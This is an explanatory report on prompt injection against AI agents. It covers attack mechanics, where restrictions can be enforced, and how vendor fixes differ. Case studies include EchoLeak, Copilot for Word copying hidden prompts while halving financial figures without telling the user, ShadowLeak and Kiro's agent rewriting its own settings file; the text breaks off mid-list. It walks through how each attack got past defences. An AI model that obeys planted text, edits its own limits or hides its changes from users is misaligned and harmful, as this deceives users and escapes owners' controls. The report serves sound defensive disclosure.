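# Prompt injection against AI agents, and what software updates can and cannot fix

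## How text on a page can override an agent's settings

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody places text where a language model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, send messages or run commands. Ordinary software called the harness feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and enforces rules on those calls. Owners and vendors set limits, called configured restrictions, on what an agent may do. They may write these into a prompt, a settings file or a sandbox, which is an enclosure outside the model that restricts the files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

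The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual example was a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the text comes from a third party. The attacker needs no access to the victim's chatbot, only a way to leave the text on a web page, in a code repository or in an email that the victim's model will later retrieve. Greshake and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and found that it picked up instructions from a web page even when they were invisible to the person viewing it.

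Vendors respond to a successful attack by releasing an update. Whether the owner's restriction holds afterwards depends on where it was set and what the update changed. Judging either requires knowing how a sentence planted on a page affects the agent.

### One request, step by step

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple task in which a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email from Alice and draft a reply.

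1. The harness begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the vendor or owner. It adds descriptions of the available tools and then the user's request. It converts all of this into tokens, word fragments that the model handles as numbers, and passes them to the model as a single sequence.
2. The model continues the sequence. Its output at this point is a tool call: fetch the newest message from Alice.
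3. The harness recognises the call, checks it against its rules and runs it.
4. The mail server returns the message. The harness appends the text to the same sequence and runs the model again.
5. The model continues from there, with a summary or with another tool call, which the harness checks and runs as before.

A planted sentence enters at step 4. Suppose Alice has forwarded a stranger's message that contains a line, in white text on a white background, asking for copies of recent invoices to be sent to an outside address. The harness copies the line into the sequence with everything else, so the sequence now holds the owner's rules, the user's request and the stranger's request. The model computes its next output from all of them together. If that output is a call to the tool that sends mail, the harness receives a well-formed call that doesn't record whose request led to it.

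Vendors use special tokens, or role tags, to mark each part of the sequence as system prompt, user message, model output or tool result. They train their models to give the system prompt the most authority and tool results none. But the models do not depend on these tags to separate instructions from data.

The clearest evidence comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). They trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to each token. The training data consisted of identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so that only the tags could make a difference. They then took the users' words from 200 real conversations, put them inside the tags for tool output, and ran them through four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Despite the tool-output tags, the text sounded like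 a user and registered as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent depending on the model. The average probability for tool output never passed 20 per cent.

Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to have an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most. Earlier studies had shown models ignoring the intended ranking of roles, but their results could not show whether a model mistook the source of a text or recognised it and complied anyway. The activations favour the first explanation, at least for these four models. Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and their method assumes that a role corresponds to a direction in the model's activations.

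In a separate test by the same group, plainly worded injections succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time against most models and 26 per cent of the time against one small model. A disguised version of the same attack succeeded 56 to 70 per cent of the time against every model tested. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from. If so, a low success rate for known attacks is little evidence that a model will resist new ones.

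### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with data being mistaken for instructions before, in an attack called SQL injection. A web shop might look up customers by pasting whatever they type in the name field into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a customer types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, it becomes part of the query and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with an empty slot for the name, and the database determines from that query what operation to perform. The name is sent separately and can only fill the slot. The database treats whatever the customer types as a name, however it is worded, so the defence doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases.

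A language model has no separate slot for data, as a parameterised SQL query does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The tool should follow the recruiter's instruction and treat the candidate's CV as data, but a hidden line in the CV asking for approval can end up working as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 because security staff who knew SQL injection well kept assuming that prompt injection must have the same kind of cure. He explains that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts what follows from all the text so far. Developers can make injection harder by enclosing outside content in markers, but these don't give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives, because they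 are more text for the same prediction.

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges tricks into using them. A mail agent is an example. The stranger cannot open the user's mailbox, but the agent can, and the stranger can write to the agent. Engineers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the flaw completely. Researchers who retrain models against injection dispute this. The practical advice is the same either way, which is to assume that the attacker may gain direct use of every tool the agent can call and to ask whether that would be tolerable. Some newer designs rebuild the missing separation outside the model, in the harness.

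### Four places for a restriction

An owner who wants to stop the mail agent from writing to strangers can set that limit in four places. A planted sentence can override the limit in only some of them.

The easiest setting to override is a rule written in the model's own instructions, either in the system prompt or in a file of notes that the harness loads at the start. Such a rule and the attacker's planted request are both text in one sequence, so the attacker competes on nearly equal terms. Ye and colleagues found that the model represents a token less as system text the later it appears in the sequence, and that inserting extra system tags made no difference. A rule at the end of a long system prompt could therefore carry less weight than one at the top. Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but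 do not change what the program permits.

The harness decides which actions to permit. In Claude Code, the owner lists actions to deny, actions to ask about and actions to allow. The harness checks each proposed action against the lists in that order, and the first match decides. The text of an email can't change the result of that check, but it can change what the model proposes, and a rule that matches text catches only the forms its author foresaw. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which publishes code to a remote server. The rule misses the same operation when an option is placed between the two words. Anthropic therefore tells owners that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually produces but is not a security boundary around the program that the command runs. Every deny list has this weakness because it permits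 anything it doesn't name. An allowlist refuses unforeseen forms because it permits only what it names.

Some harness rules depend on a model's judgement. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and other agents use a second language model to judge whether a step looks safe. If the second model reads the attacker's text, the attacker can try to manipulate that model too. Xiang and colleagues would still use such a judge for decisions too varied for fixed rules, but only where the surrounding system keeps raw outside text away from it and gives it one narrow question. An owner who sees a rule labelled "enforced by the harness" therefore also needs to know whether code or a model makes the decision.

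The sandbox works at a lower level. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the owner defines which files and network domains commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on every shell command and every process it starts, regardless of how or why the model wrote the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an announcement of the feature, claims that sandboxing leaves a successful injection "fully isolated". That is the vendor's description of the design, and it holds only for what the sandbox encloses. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands, while permission rules govern the built-in tools for reading and editing files, and both routes can reach the same files. The University of Vermont's user guide warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses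 in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues more generally that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, and on that basis sorts 116 papers by the component they concern.

The last place is outside the agent, in the permissions of the account it uses. If the mail provider has granted read access only, its server rejects any attempt to send, even if the model, the harness and the sandbox have all let it through, and text on a page cannot change that either. But account permissions are coarse. If the user wants the agent to send replies, the account must be able to send, and the server will then accept both a reply to Alice and an email sending invoices to a stranger, because both are valid requests from an authorised client. Mayur Sewani of the security vendor Forcepoint told Infosecurity Magazine, for *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild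 Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, that "the impact scales with AI privilege" and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

An attacker can use injected text to try to talk the model out of its instructions and any rule that the model itself applies. Where fixed rules, sandboxes or account permissions limit the agent, the attacker has to find an action that those limits already allow. This assumes that the agent can't edit the file that sets its limits, and some agents have been able to do so.

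### What an update can change

A vendor who learns of a successful injection can change the model's weights, the filters that scan incoming or outgoing text, the code of the harness, or the default settings. How strong a guarantee the vendor can give about the update depends on which of these it changes.

Further training gives a model new weights that make it less likely to follow planted instructions, but it may still follow some. Testers can measure the drop using the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. Filters also only lower the probability that an attack succeeds. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. Google's security team takes a similar view of its own hosted office suite in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt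 injections*, where Gavish (2026) writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

A fault in harness code, unlike one in the model, is an ordinary software fault. If a rule fails to match a certain form of command, a programmer can correct the rule and write a test to confirm that it now blocks that form. But the patch doesn't make the model less likely to propose other forbidden actions, so the model can remain open to injection even when the harness is fully patched.

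Default settings are easy to overlook because changing one doesn't fix any code. For example, OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines. According to its documentation as of May 2026, in a setup with a single trusted operator, the agent runs commands on the host without an approval prompt unless the owner tightens the setting. OpenClaw describes this as an intentional choice for convenience and "not a vulnerability by itself". An owner may reasonably disagree, but a scanner for known flaws will not report it. If a vendor tightens a default, the change may not reach an owner whose settings file still contains the old value.

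Small changes in harness code can also alter what a setting or keystroke does. Claude Code lets users attach a comment when answering a permission request. Before version 2.1.235, according to Anthropic's notes, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a file permission request approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. Since that version, the same keys close the field. A reviewer who checked only the settings file would not have seen this change.

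Updates also reach users of hosted and installed products differently. When the vendor of a hosted product, such as an assistant inside a web mail service, changes its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once. This server-side patch is quick, but customers usually cannot inspect it, postpone it or go back to the previous version to compare. With an installed product, the fix protects nobody until the owner updates, and old versions may stay in use for months. However, owners can check which version they have. The vendor can publish an advisory, a public notice of the flaw and the versions it affects, and the flaw can receive a CVE, the identifier that scanners use to track it. Many agents have both hosted and installed parts. Claude Code's harness runs on the user's machine and the model runs on a server, so the model can change while the harness's version number stays the same.

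A restriction that fails today may have one of three histories, each with a different remedy. If the mail agent's rule against writing to strangers never worked for addresses in the "copy to" field, the flaw has been present since the first release and no earlier version is safe. If the rule covered that field in version 3 but not in version 4, perhaps because somebody rewrote the address check, the failure is a regression, which means a restriction that held in one version fails in a later one. The owner can go back to version 3 until the regression is fixed, provided version 3 has no worse flaw. The third possibility is an incomplete fix, a patch that stops the reported attack but leaves a variant of it working. For instance, a patch might add the "copy to" field to the check but omit calendar invitations. An incomplete fix is probably the most awkward of the three for owners, because the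 patched version now counts as safe.

Telling a regression from an older weakness requires testing the same restriction on more than one version. A newly discovered attack is not evidence of a regression, because the old version may have been just as vulnerable. For model weights, a regression is statistical. If a model resists 98 of 100 attempts and its successor resists 90, the successor has regressed, even though the older model never enforced the restriction absolutely.

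### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of what is known about prompt injection comes from researchers attacking their own test accounts. In 2026, two companies published surveys of injections that strangers had planted on the web.

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. A naive search turned up mostly articles about prompt injection, so Google's threat-intelligence teams matched well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place in its document, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries or to promote a business, and notices meant to keep AI crawlers away. A small number were written to steal data, and several to make an assistant delete files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion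 example it printed was unlikely to succeed, and it found no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

The most widely quoted figure from this report is a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss injections worded differently.

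Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. It writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique and describes twelve cases and 22 ways of building or hiding an injection. The cases include a page with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a payment account, a shop with instructions to buy running shoes, and a blog with instructions to write the word "cabbage" several million times. The most elaborate case, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, is an advertisement for "military" glasses. Its page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it.

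The most common aim among Unit 42's detections was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 per cent in the report's text but 5.5 per cent in its chart). Unit 42 does not state how many pages these shares represent. It grades severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden line asking an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent ever obeyed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement got past a working ad-review system. Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect these injections, and the report recommends them.

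The two surveys differ more in tone than in substance. Both found plenty of planted text, most of it crude, and neither documents an agent that carried out a planted instruction and did damage. Other vendors have found more examples. Forcepoint counted ten new injections on live sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a Zscaler report on two campaigns that pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One ran a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

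However, a crawl of the public web is unlikely to find attacks like the one on the mail agent. An attacker targeting one company has no reason to leave the text where a search engine can index it. Greshake and colleagues had already listed email as a delivery route in 2023, and public archives don't include messages in private inboxes. Although the low count of harmful cases on the open web is good evidence about opportunistic attackers, it is very weak evidence about targeted attacks.

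## Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT: fixes made on the vendor's servers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and sends the most relevant passages to a language model. An outsider who can't log in to a company's Copilot can still add text to what it searches by emailing an employee.

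In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, discovered that a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker's server. They named the attack EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the fullest account. Ravia heads the research team that found the flaw, and his report also promotes Aim's filters against such attacks.

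### The defences that EchoLeak passed

Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the victim does have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume an employee who occasionally asks Copilot to summarise recent mail or find information about a project. The attack begins when Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with other material. To make that likely, Aim wrote one long email with sections on ordinary staff questions, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the same instructions in each.

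Once Copilot's search had found the email, the attack had to pass these defences:

1. Microsoft uses classifiers to detect injected instructions before they reach the model. Aim worded the email as if it were asking the employee to do something and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifiers let it through.
2. Copilot removes links to outside websites from its answers. This matters because a web address can carry data: whoever runs the site sees the full address that a visitor requests. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language, but missed a less common one.
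3. The same filter was meant to remove outside images, and it had the same gap. Images made the click unnecessary, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer.
4. Copilot's web page has a content security policy, an allowlist of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it. Aim therefore looked for a permitted domain that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did this, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did it without any invitation.
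5. Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have led the victim to the email. The email asked its reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

The link filter and the content security policy are ordinary software that a patch can correct, unlike the classifier and the model. Aim's attack needed weaknesses in both kinds of component. Without the software faults, the model might still have followed the email's instructions, but the data could not have been sent out automatically by this route.

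Ravia proposes calling the underlying problem "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted outsider directs the model to trusted internal data. He argues that a narrow name helps engineers build a narrow defence, as "stack overflow" did for an older class of software bug. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, sees no need for a new term. He thinks the same problem arises in any system that combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison's description is probably more useful to an owner, since it applies to products that Aim never examined.

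### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has given little public detail about which step of the attack it blocked. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had updated its products, that customers didn't need to do anything and that further protective measures would follow, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), published on the day of disclosure. Ravia describes the attack in detail but not the fix.

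Reddy and Gujral give more detail. They write that Copilot now strips the less common link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft "reportedly" added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. They cite no source for either change and ran no tests of their own. The first change, if they are right about it, acts on the incoming email, but Aim exploited a gap in the filter on outgoing answers. An attacker could in principle describe a link in words and let the model write it. Microsoft would therefore have had good reason to repair the outgoing filter as well, but the public accounts don't establish that it did.

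Microsoft needed two attempts to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further security problems around the flaw in May. He said the process took five months, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. This was partly because the attack was new, he said, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

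A year later, researchers at the security vendor Varonis found another attack chain with much the same result. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* describes this attack, SearchLeak, as a combination of three flaws. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to click once, on a crafted link. The link carried text that Copilot took as a prompt, a timing fault affected how the page displayed the answer, and a Bing service relayed the request to the outside.

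Bing's domain was already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever Microsoft did about Teams, another permitted domain could still act as a relay. An allowlist restricts where a browser sends its own requests, but it doesn't stop a listed service from forwarding them elsewhere. To prevent this, Microsoft would have to examine every service behind every permitted domain, and the list had several dozen entries, some covering all of a site's subdomains.

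### Word documents that pass the attack on

On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed an attack on Copilot for Word. According to Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, hidden text in a source document makes Copilot falsify the report it is drafting and then copy the hidden text into that report. Blocking a route for data to leave the company wouldn't have helped, because the attack doesn't send any data out.

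*Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the demonstration. Måløy hid the instructions as white text on a white background. Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model received the hidden lines as ordinary text. One part told Copilot to change the document, and the other told it to copy and conceal the instructions, supposedly to track sources and keep the page readable. Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, added the instructions at the end in white eight-point type and mentioned neither change to the user.

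Måløy then removed the original malicious file and used only the infected report as a source for the next quarter's report. Copilot halved the new figures too and passed the instructions on to the new report. In one test he hadn't attached the malicious file, but Copilot found it while searching his OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, for relevant material. The file was in a separate folder from the other sources.

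The attack spreads only when somebody drafts or edits another document with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources. Måløy doesn't report any use of the technique by criminals, and he withheld the full text of his instructions. He acknowledges an earlier laboratory demonstration, Morris II, in which self-copying prompts spread among email assistants. He claims that his is among the first public demonstrations through documents in a mainstream office product.

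Microsoft made two attempts to stop the attack before he published:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the flaw to Microsoft with instructions for reproducing it, videos and the exact prompts. |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and begins work on a mitigation. |
| 3 April | The first mitigation goes live with a new feature, Edit with Copilot. |
| 9 April | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works. The same day, new wording with a different task, altering financial figures, succeeds. |
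| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case. |
| 8 June | Microsoft asks him to move publication to 15 July. |
| 14 July | The second mitigation goes live: Copilot for Word moves to the model GPT-5.5. |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. |
| 28 July | He publishes, 144 days after his report. The attack still works with all current mitigations in place. |

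The attack with the halved figures, which most press coverage describes, is therefore the version Måløy wrote after the first mitigation. That mitigation stopped the wording he had originally sent to Microsoft, but he got past it by changing the wording and the task.

The result of the second mitigation is harder to interpret. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes Måløy as breaking the fix, but the test he lists for 15 July used GPT-5.6, not the GPT-5.5 that Microsoft had deployed the day before. His conclusion that the weakness remained exploitable is well supported, since the attack still worked on an even newer model. But the test doesn't show how GPT-5.5 compared with the model it replaced. Måløy also doesn't give an attack success rate, and he could still have reproduced the attack if an upgrade had cut successful attempts from nine in ten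 to one in ten. Measuring whether changing the model had any effect would take many more attempts.

Måløy thanks Microsoft's product and security teams in his post for working with him, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. But The Hacker News searched the public databases and found neither a CVE nor a separate Microsoft advisory for the Word flaw. Microsoft says in its general guidance that its injection classifiers help block high-risk prompts but may not be available in every Copilot scenario. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy has said whether the classifiers detect his exact text. In its Polish report *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, Telepolis adds that Måløy offered Microsoft two more weeks after the July test and that another fix was in preparation.

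Måløy had waited for fixes before publishing his two earlier Copilot findings. This time the agreed period had run out and no robust fix was available. He described the weakness without publishing the text that exploits it, because he reasoned that organisations couldn't reduce a risk they hadn't heard of. He recommends that users treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot and check the result before sharing it.

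That advice is sensible but hard to follow for this attack. A reader won't see white text on the page, and the file that spreads the infection may be a colleague's report. This also limits any defence that treats only external content as untrusted, because once Copilot has copied the instructions into an internal document, that document no longer counts as external. Måløy suggests that generated documents should record their sources and the changes the model made. According to Telepolis, this wouldn't prevent an infection but would help an organisation trace one later.

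### Copilot Studio and a disputed patch

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. In February 2025 the security vendor Zenity reported that an email could make such an agent leak the data connected to it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* warns owners against letting messages from just anyone trigger an agent. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months, but did not tell Zenity what it had changed.

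Zenity therefore tested the service from outside. In a version of its report published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity concludes that Microsoft had mainly relied on classifiers and that Zenity's payload "got specifically blacklisted". Zenity inferred this from which inputs the service rejected, and it sells security for AI agents. But Måløy had a similar experience with the first Word mitigation, after which the reported wording stopped working but a different wording succeeded.

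The second Copilot Studio case, ShareLeak, is better known but less certain. Capsule Security, another vendor in this field, reported it to Microsoft on 24 November 2025. An attacker could submit text through a SharePoint form, and an agent processing the form would treat the text as instructions. Microsoft patched the service on 15 January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the official record, classes the flaw as command injection and describes the result as exposure of sensitive information to an attacker who needs no login.

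The available evidence doesn't establish that this patch failed, although some coverage claims it did. VentureBeat's headline was *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, but its article places the leak during Capsule's testing and doesn't describe data leaving the patched service. An unsigned Claw Times article that draws on VentureBeat's says Capsule found that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. An incomplete fix is possible and would fit the other cases, but establishing it would require a dated test, carried out after 15 January, in which data still leaked.

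Capsule disclosed a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce at the same time. Claw Times quotes Salesforce as saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described", meaning Capsule's attack. Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for actions that an agent takes by email. Confirmation can also stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, if the person asked to confirm notices what is wrong.

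### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI's ChatGPT includes Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and compiles reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. In 2025, the security vendor Radware found that a crafted email could exploit this access, in an attack called ShadowLeak. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), hidden instructions in the email told the agent to look for sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that information. Radware reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

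In EchoLeak, the data leak began with a request from the victim's browser. In ShadowLeak, the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so it might have left no trace in the user's browser, the company's monitoring software or any device in the office.

According to Radware, OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT handles web addresses. The agent could still open an address exactly as given, but it could no longer add information to it. This removed the step ShadowLeak depended on, however the email was worded.

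Radware then found a variant, ZombieAgent, in which the agent did not have to alter any addresses. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for a different character, and the agent spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order. OpenAI fixed this variant on 16 December 2025.

ShadowLeak put the data in the address itself, while ZombieAgent conveyed it one character at a time through which addresses the agent opened. A rule about how the agent composes an address can't prevent ZombieAgent's method, because every request complies with the rule. To stop it, OpenAI would have to limit which addresses the agent may open, or how it may choose among them. The first fix still helped, because sending text one character at a time is slow and suits a short code or a name better than a whole mailbox.

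### Blocking a wording, closing an exit, changing the model

A vendor can quickly block a known wording, which protects customers from anyone who just copies a published attack. But like any deny list, the block misses wordings that aren't on it. Ravia explains that training a classifier doesn't easily solve this, because good collections of real injections are scarce, while the possible subjects, tones and languages are almost unlimited. Måløy confirmed the block and found a working replacement on the same day.

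If the vendor blocks the routes by which data leaves, an attacker may deceive the model and still receive nothing. Reddy and Gujral compare several defences against each step of EchoLeak. They judge that a strict content security policy, controls on web addresses and a proxy that accepts only signed image requests would each stop the automatic leak, but that marking outside text within the prompt would not. Their ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. They present the comparison as theoretical and state that they ran no experiments, although one passage refers to "our tests".

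This approach has two limits. First, an agent usually needs some outside contact to do useful work, and each permitted route may carry data in a way its designers overlooked, as the Teams relay and ZombieAgent's prepared addresses did. Second, many harmful actions don't require sending data out. Måløy's attack put false figures in the report, where an employee might rely on them.

Of these measures, only changing the model acts on its tendency to obey planted text, so it could reduce attacks by every route, including undiscovered ones. But it makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out, and the next model may behave differently. In the Word case, Microsoft's main repair was a model change, so customers still face some risk. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy has published an estimate of that risk.

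Customers can usefully ask a vendor which of these fixes it made. "We fixed EchoLeak" could mean that Copilot rejects Aim's email, that its answers can no longer load outside images, or that a newer model is less likely to comply. Only the second fix would still protect the customer if the model followed instructions in a differently worded email, and it would only prevent leaks that depend on loading outside images.

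### What customers can and cannot check

A server-side patch also makes disclosure safer because it reaches every customer at once. Aim waited until the repair was complete, and could then publish the attack in detail without giving criminals a method that still worked against customers who hadn't updated.

Vendors can distribute a server-side fix quickly, but making one can take months. EchoLeak took about five months from discovery to final repair, and ShareLeak took 52 days from report to patch. In Måløy's case, there was still no robust fix after 144 days. Customers could not install a fix any sooner, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the EchoLeak attack.

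Some fixes to hosted products require action by the customer. iTnews contrasts two of Måløy's earlier findings. In one, a malicious web page could make Copilot save a false memory that followed the user into later sessions, and Microsoft fixed this for every customer. In the other, CVE-2026-55145, hidden instructions in an external email could change appointment times in Outlook Copilot's daily summary, insert internal material into a reply to the attacker, or make Copilot report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. The fix for this flaw works only if the customer has enabled the external sender flag in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. An administrator who assumes that Microsoft handles everything on its servers could leave the flaw open.

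When Microsoft does handle everything, its public notices give customers very little to check. The EchoLeak record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has a dash in place of the affected version, so a scanner has no version number to look for. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, is similar. Microsoft states that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the CVE for transparency. The advisory doesn't describe the fix. TechRadar urged readers in its headline to "patch now", although there was nothing for them to install.

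Severity scores estimate how serious the original flaw was and don't measure how well the repair works. Published scores for the same flaw can also differ. TechRadar reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak 10 out of 10, but Microsoft's advisory lists a base score of 6.5, alongside the separate label "critical". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

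Customers also depend heavily on the vendor to learn whether anyone used the flaw before it was fixed. The last relay in EchoLeak ran through a Microsoft service, and the ShadowLeak request came from OpenAI's side, so in both cases the vendor was better placed than the customer to find evidence. Microsoft reported that EchoLeak had affected no customers, Aim knew of none, and there is no particular reason to doubt this.

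Customers can test Copilot themselves by placing harmless instructions in a document and seeing whether it follows them. If it does, they have found a problem, but a negative result shows only that one wording failed on one day. They may not have the wording that exploits a flaw, because researchers such as Måløy withhold it while the flaw remains open. Customers also can't rerun a test on last month's service, so the best substitute for a version number is a dated record of each test, with the model's name where the vendor discloses it. Such a record quickly goes out of date. Måløy was testing Copilot for Word on GPT-5.6 one day after Microsoft had introduced GPT-5.5 as the fix.

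## Kiro and OpenClaw: agents that could rewrite their own settings

Kiro is a code editor with a built-in agent, made by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Like OpenClaw, it runs on the user's own machine, so researchers can compare old versions of either product with new ones. In both products, the agent could change the settings that were supposed to limit it.

### Why a writable settings file does not restrict an agent

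Suppose a settings file requires a coding agent to ask its owner before running any shell command. The owner lets the agent write files without asking, because its job is to write code.

If the write tool can reach the settings file, an attacker's planted text can cause the model to bypass the approval rule in two steps. The model first edits the file so that commands no longer need approval. It then proposes the attacker's command, and the harness allows it. Both checks work as designed, since the owner permitted file writing and the edited file permits the command. The rule on commands is therefore only as strong as the restrictions on writing to the file that contains it.

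Some files make the attack even shorter because they list programs that the harness or the editor starts automatically, for example when a project opens. An attacker who can get a line into such a file doesn't need the model to run anything, so rules about which commands the model may propose don't apply.

### Kiro's fix of August 2025

Kiro can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. The programs that provide these tools are called MCP servers. Kiro lists them in `mcp.json`, along with the command that starts each one. When the file changes, Kiro reloads it and runs those commands with the developer's privileges.

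Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested Kiro on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it. He describes two attacks in *AWS Kiro*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. In one, planted text made the agent edit a settings file in the project folder so that Kiro trusted every shell command. In the other, the agent added a server to `mcp.json`, and the attacker's code ran as soon as Kiro saved the file. Rehberger put the instructions in a source code comment, and the developer only had to ask Kiro about the code to trigger the attack.

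Rehberger's post records the flaws as fixed in version 0.1.42, which AWS released on 1 August. But according to AWS's October security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), that version asked for confirmation only in Kiro's Supervised mode, in which the developer reviews the agent's changes. Autopilot mode, in which the agent works without pausing, is the default, so most developers who installed the fix and left their settings alone probably gained no protection from it.

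The bulletin also lists 0.1.42 as the affected version, although the text presents it as the fix. This looks like a mistake, but 0.1.42 was still affected for anyone using Autopilot. AWS wrote that an attacker would need "local system access" to inject the instructions. Rehberger disagreed, because the instructions could also arrive in an uploaded file or a tool's response. AWS did not issue a CVE.

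### A web page that changed Kiro's list of tools

Six months later the file was still open to the agent. Nicole Fishbein of the security vendor Intezer, working with Eran Segal of Kodem Security, reported this to AWS on 11 February 2026. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, describes the attack as follows:

1. The developer asks Kiro to fetch a page of technical documentation and follow the instructions on it. Kiro asks permission to open the unfamiliar address, and the developer agrees.
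2. The page contains an extra passage, hidden in tiny white type, which presents the addition of an MCP server as a routine part of the setup.
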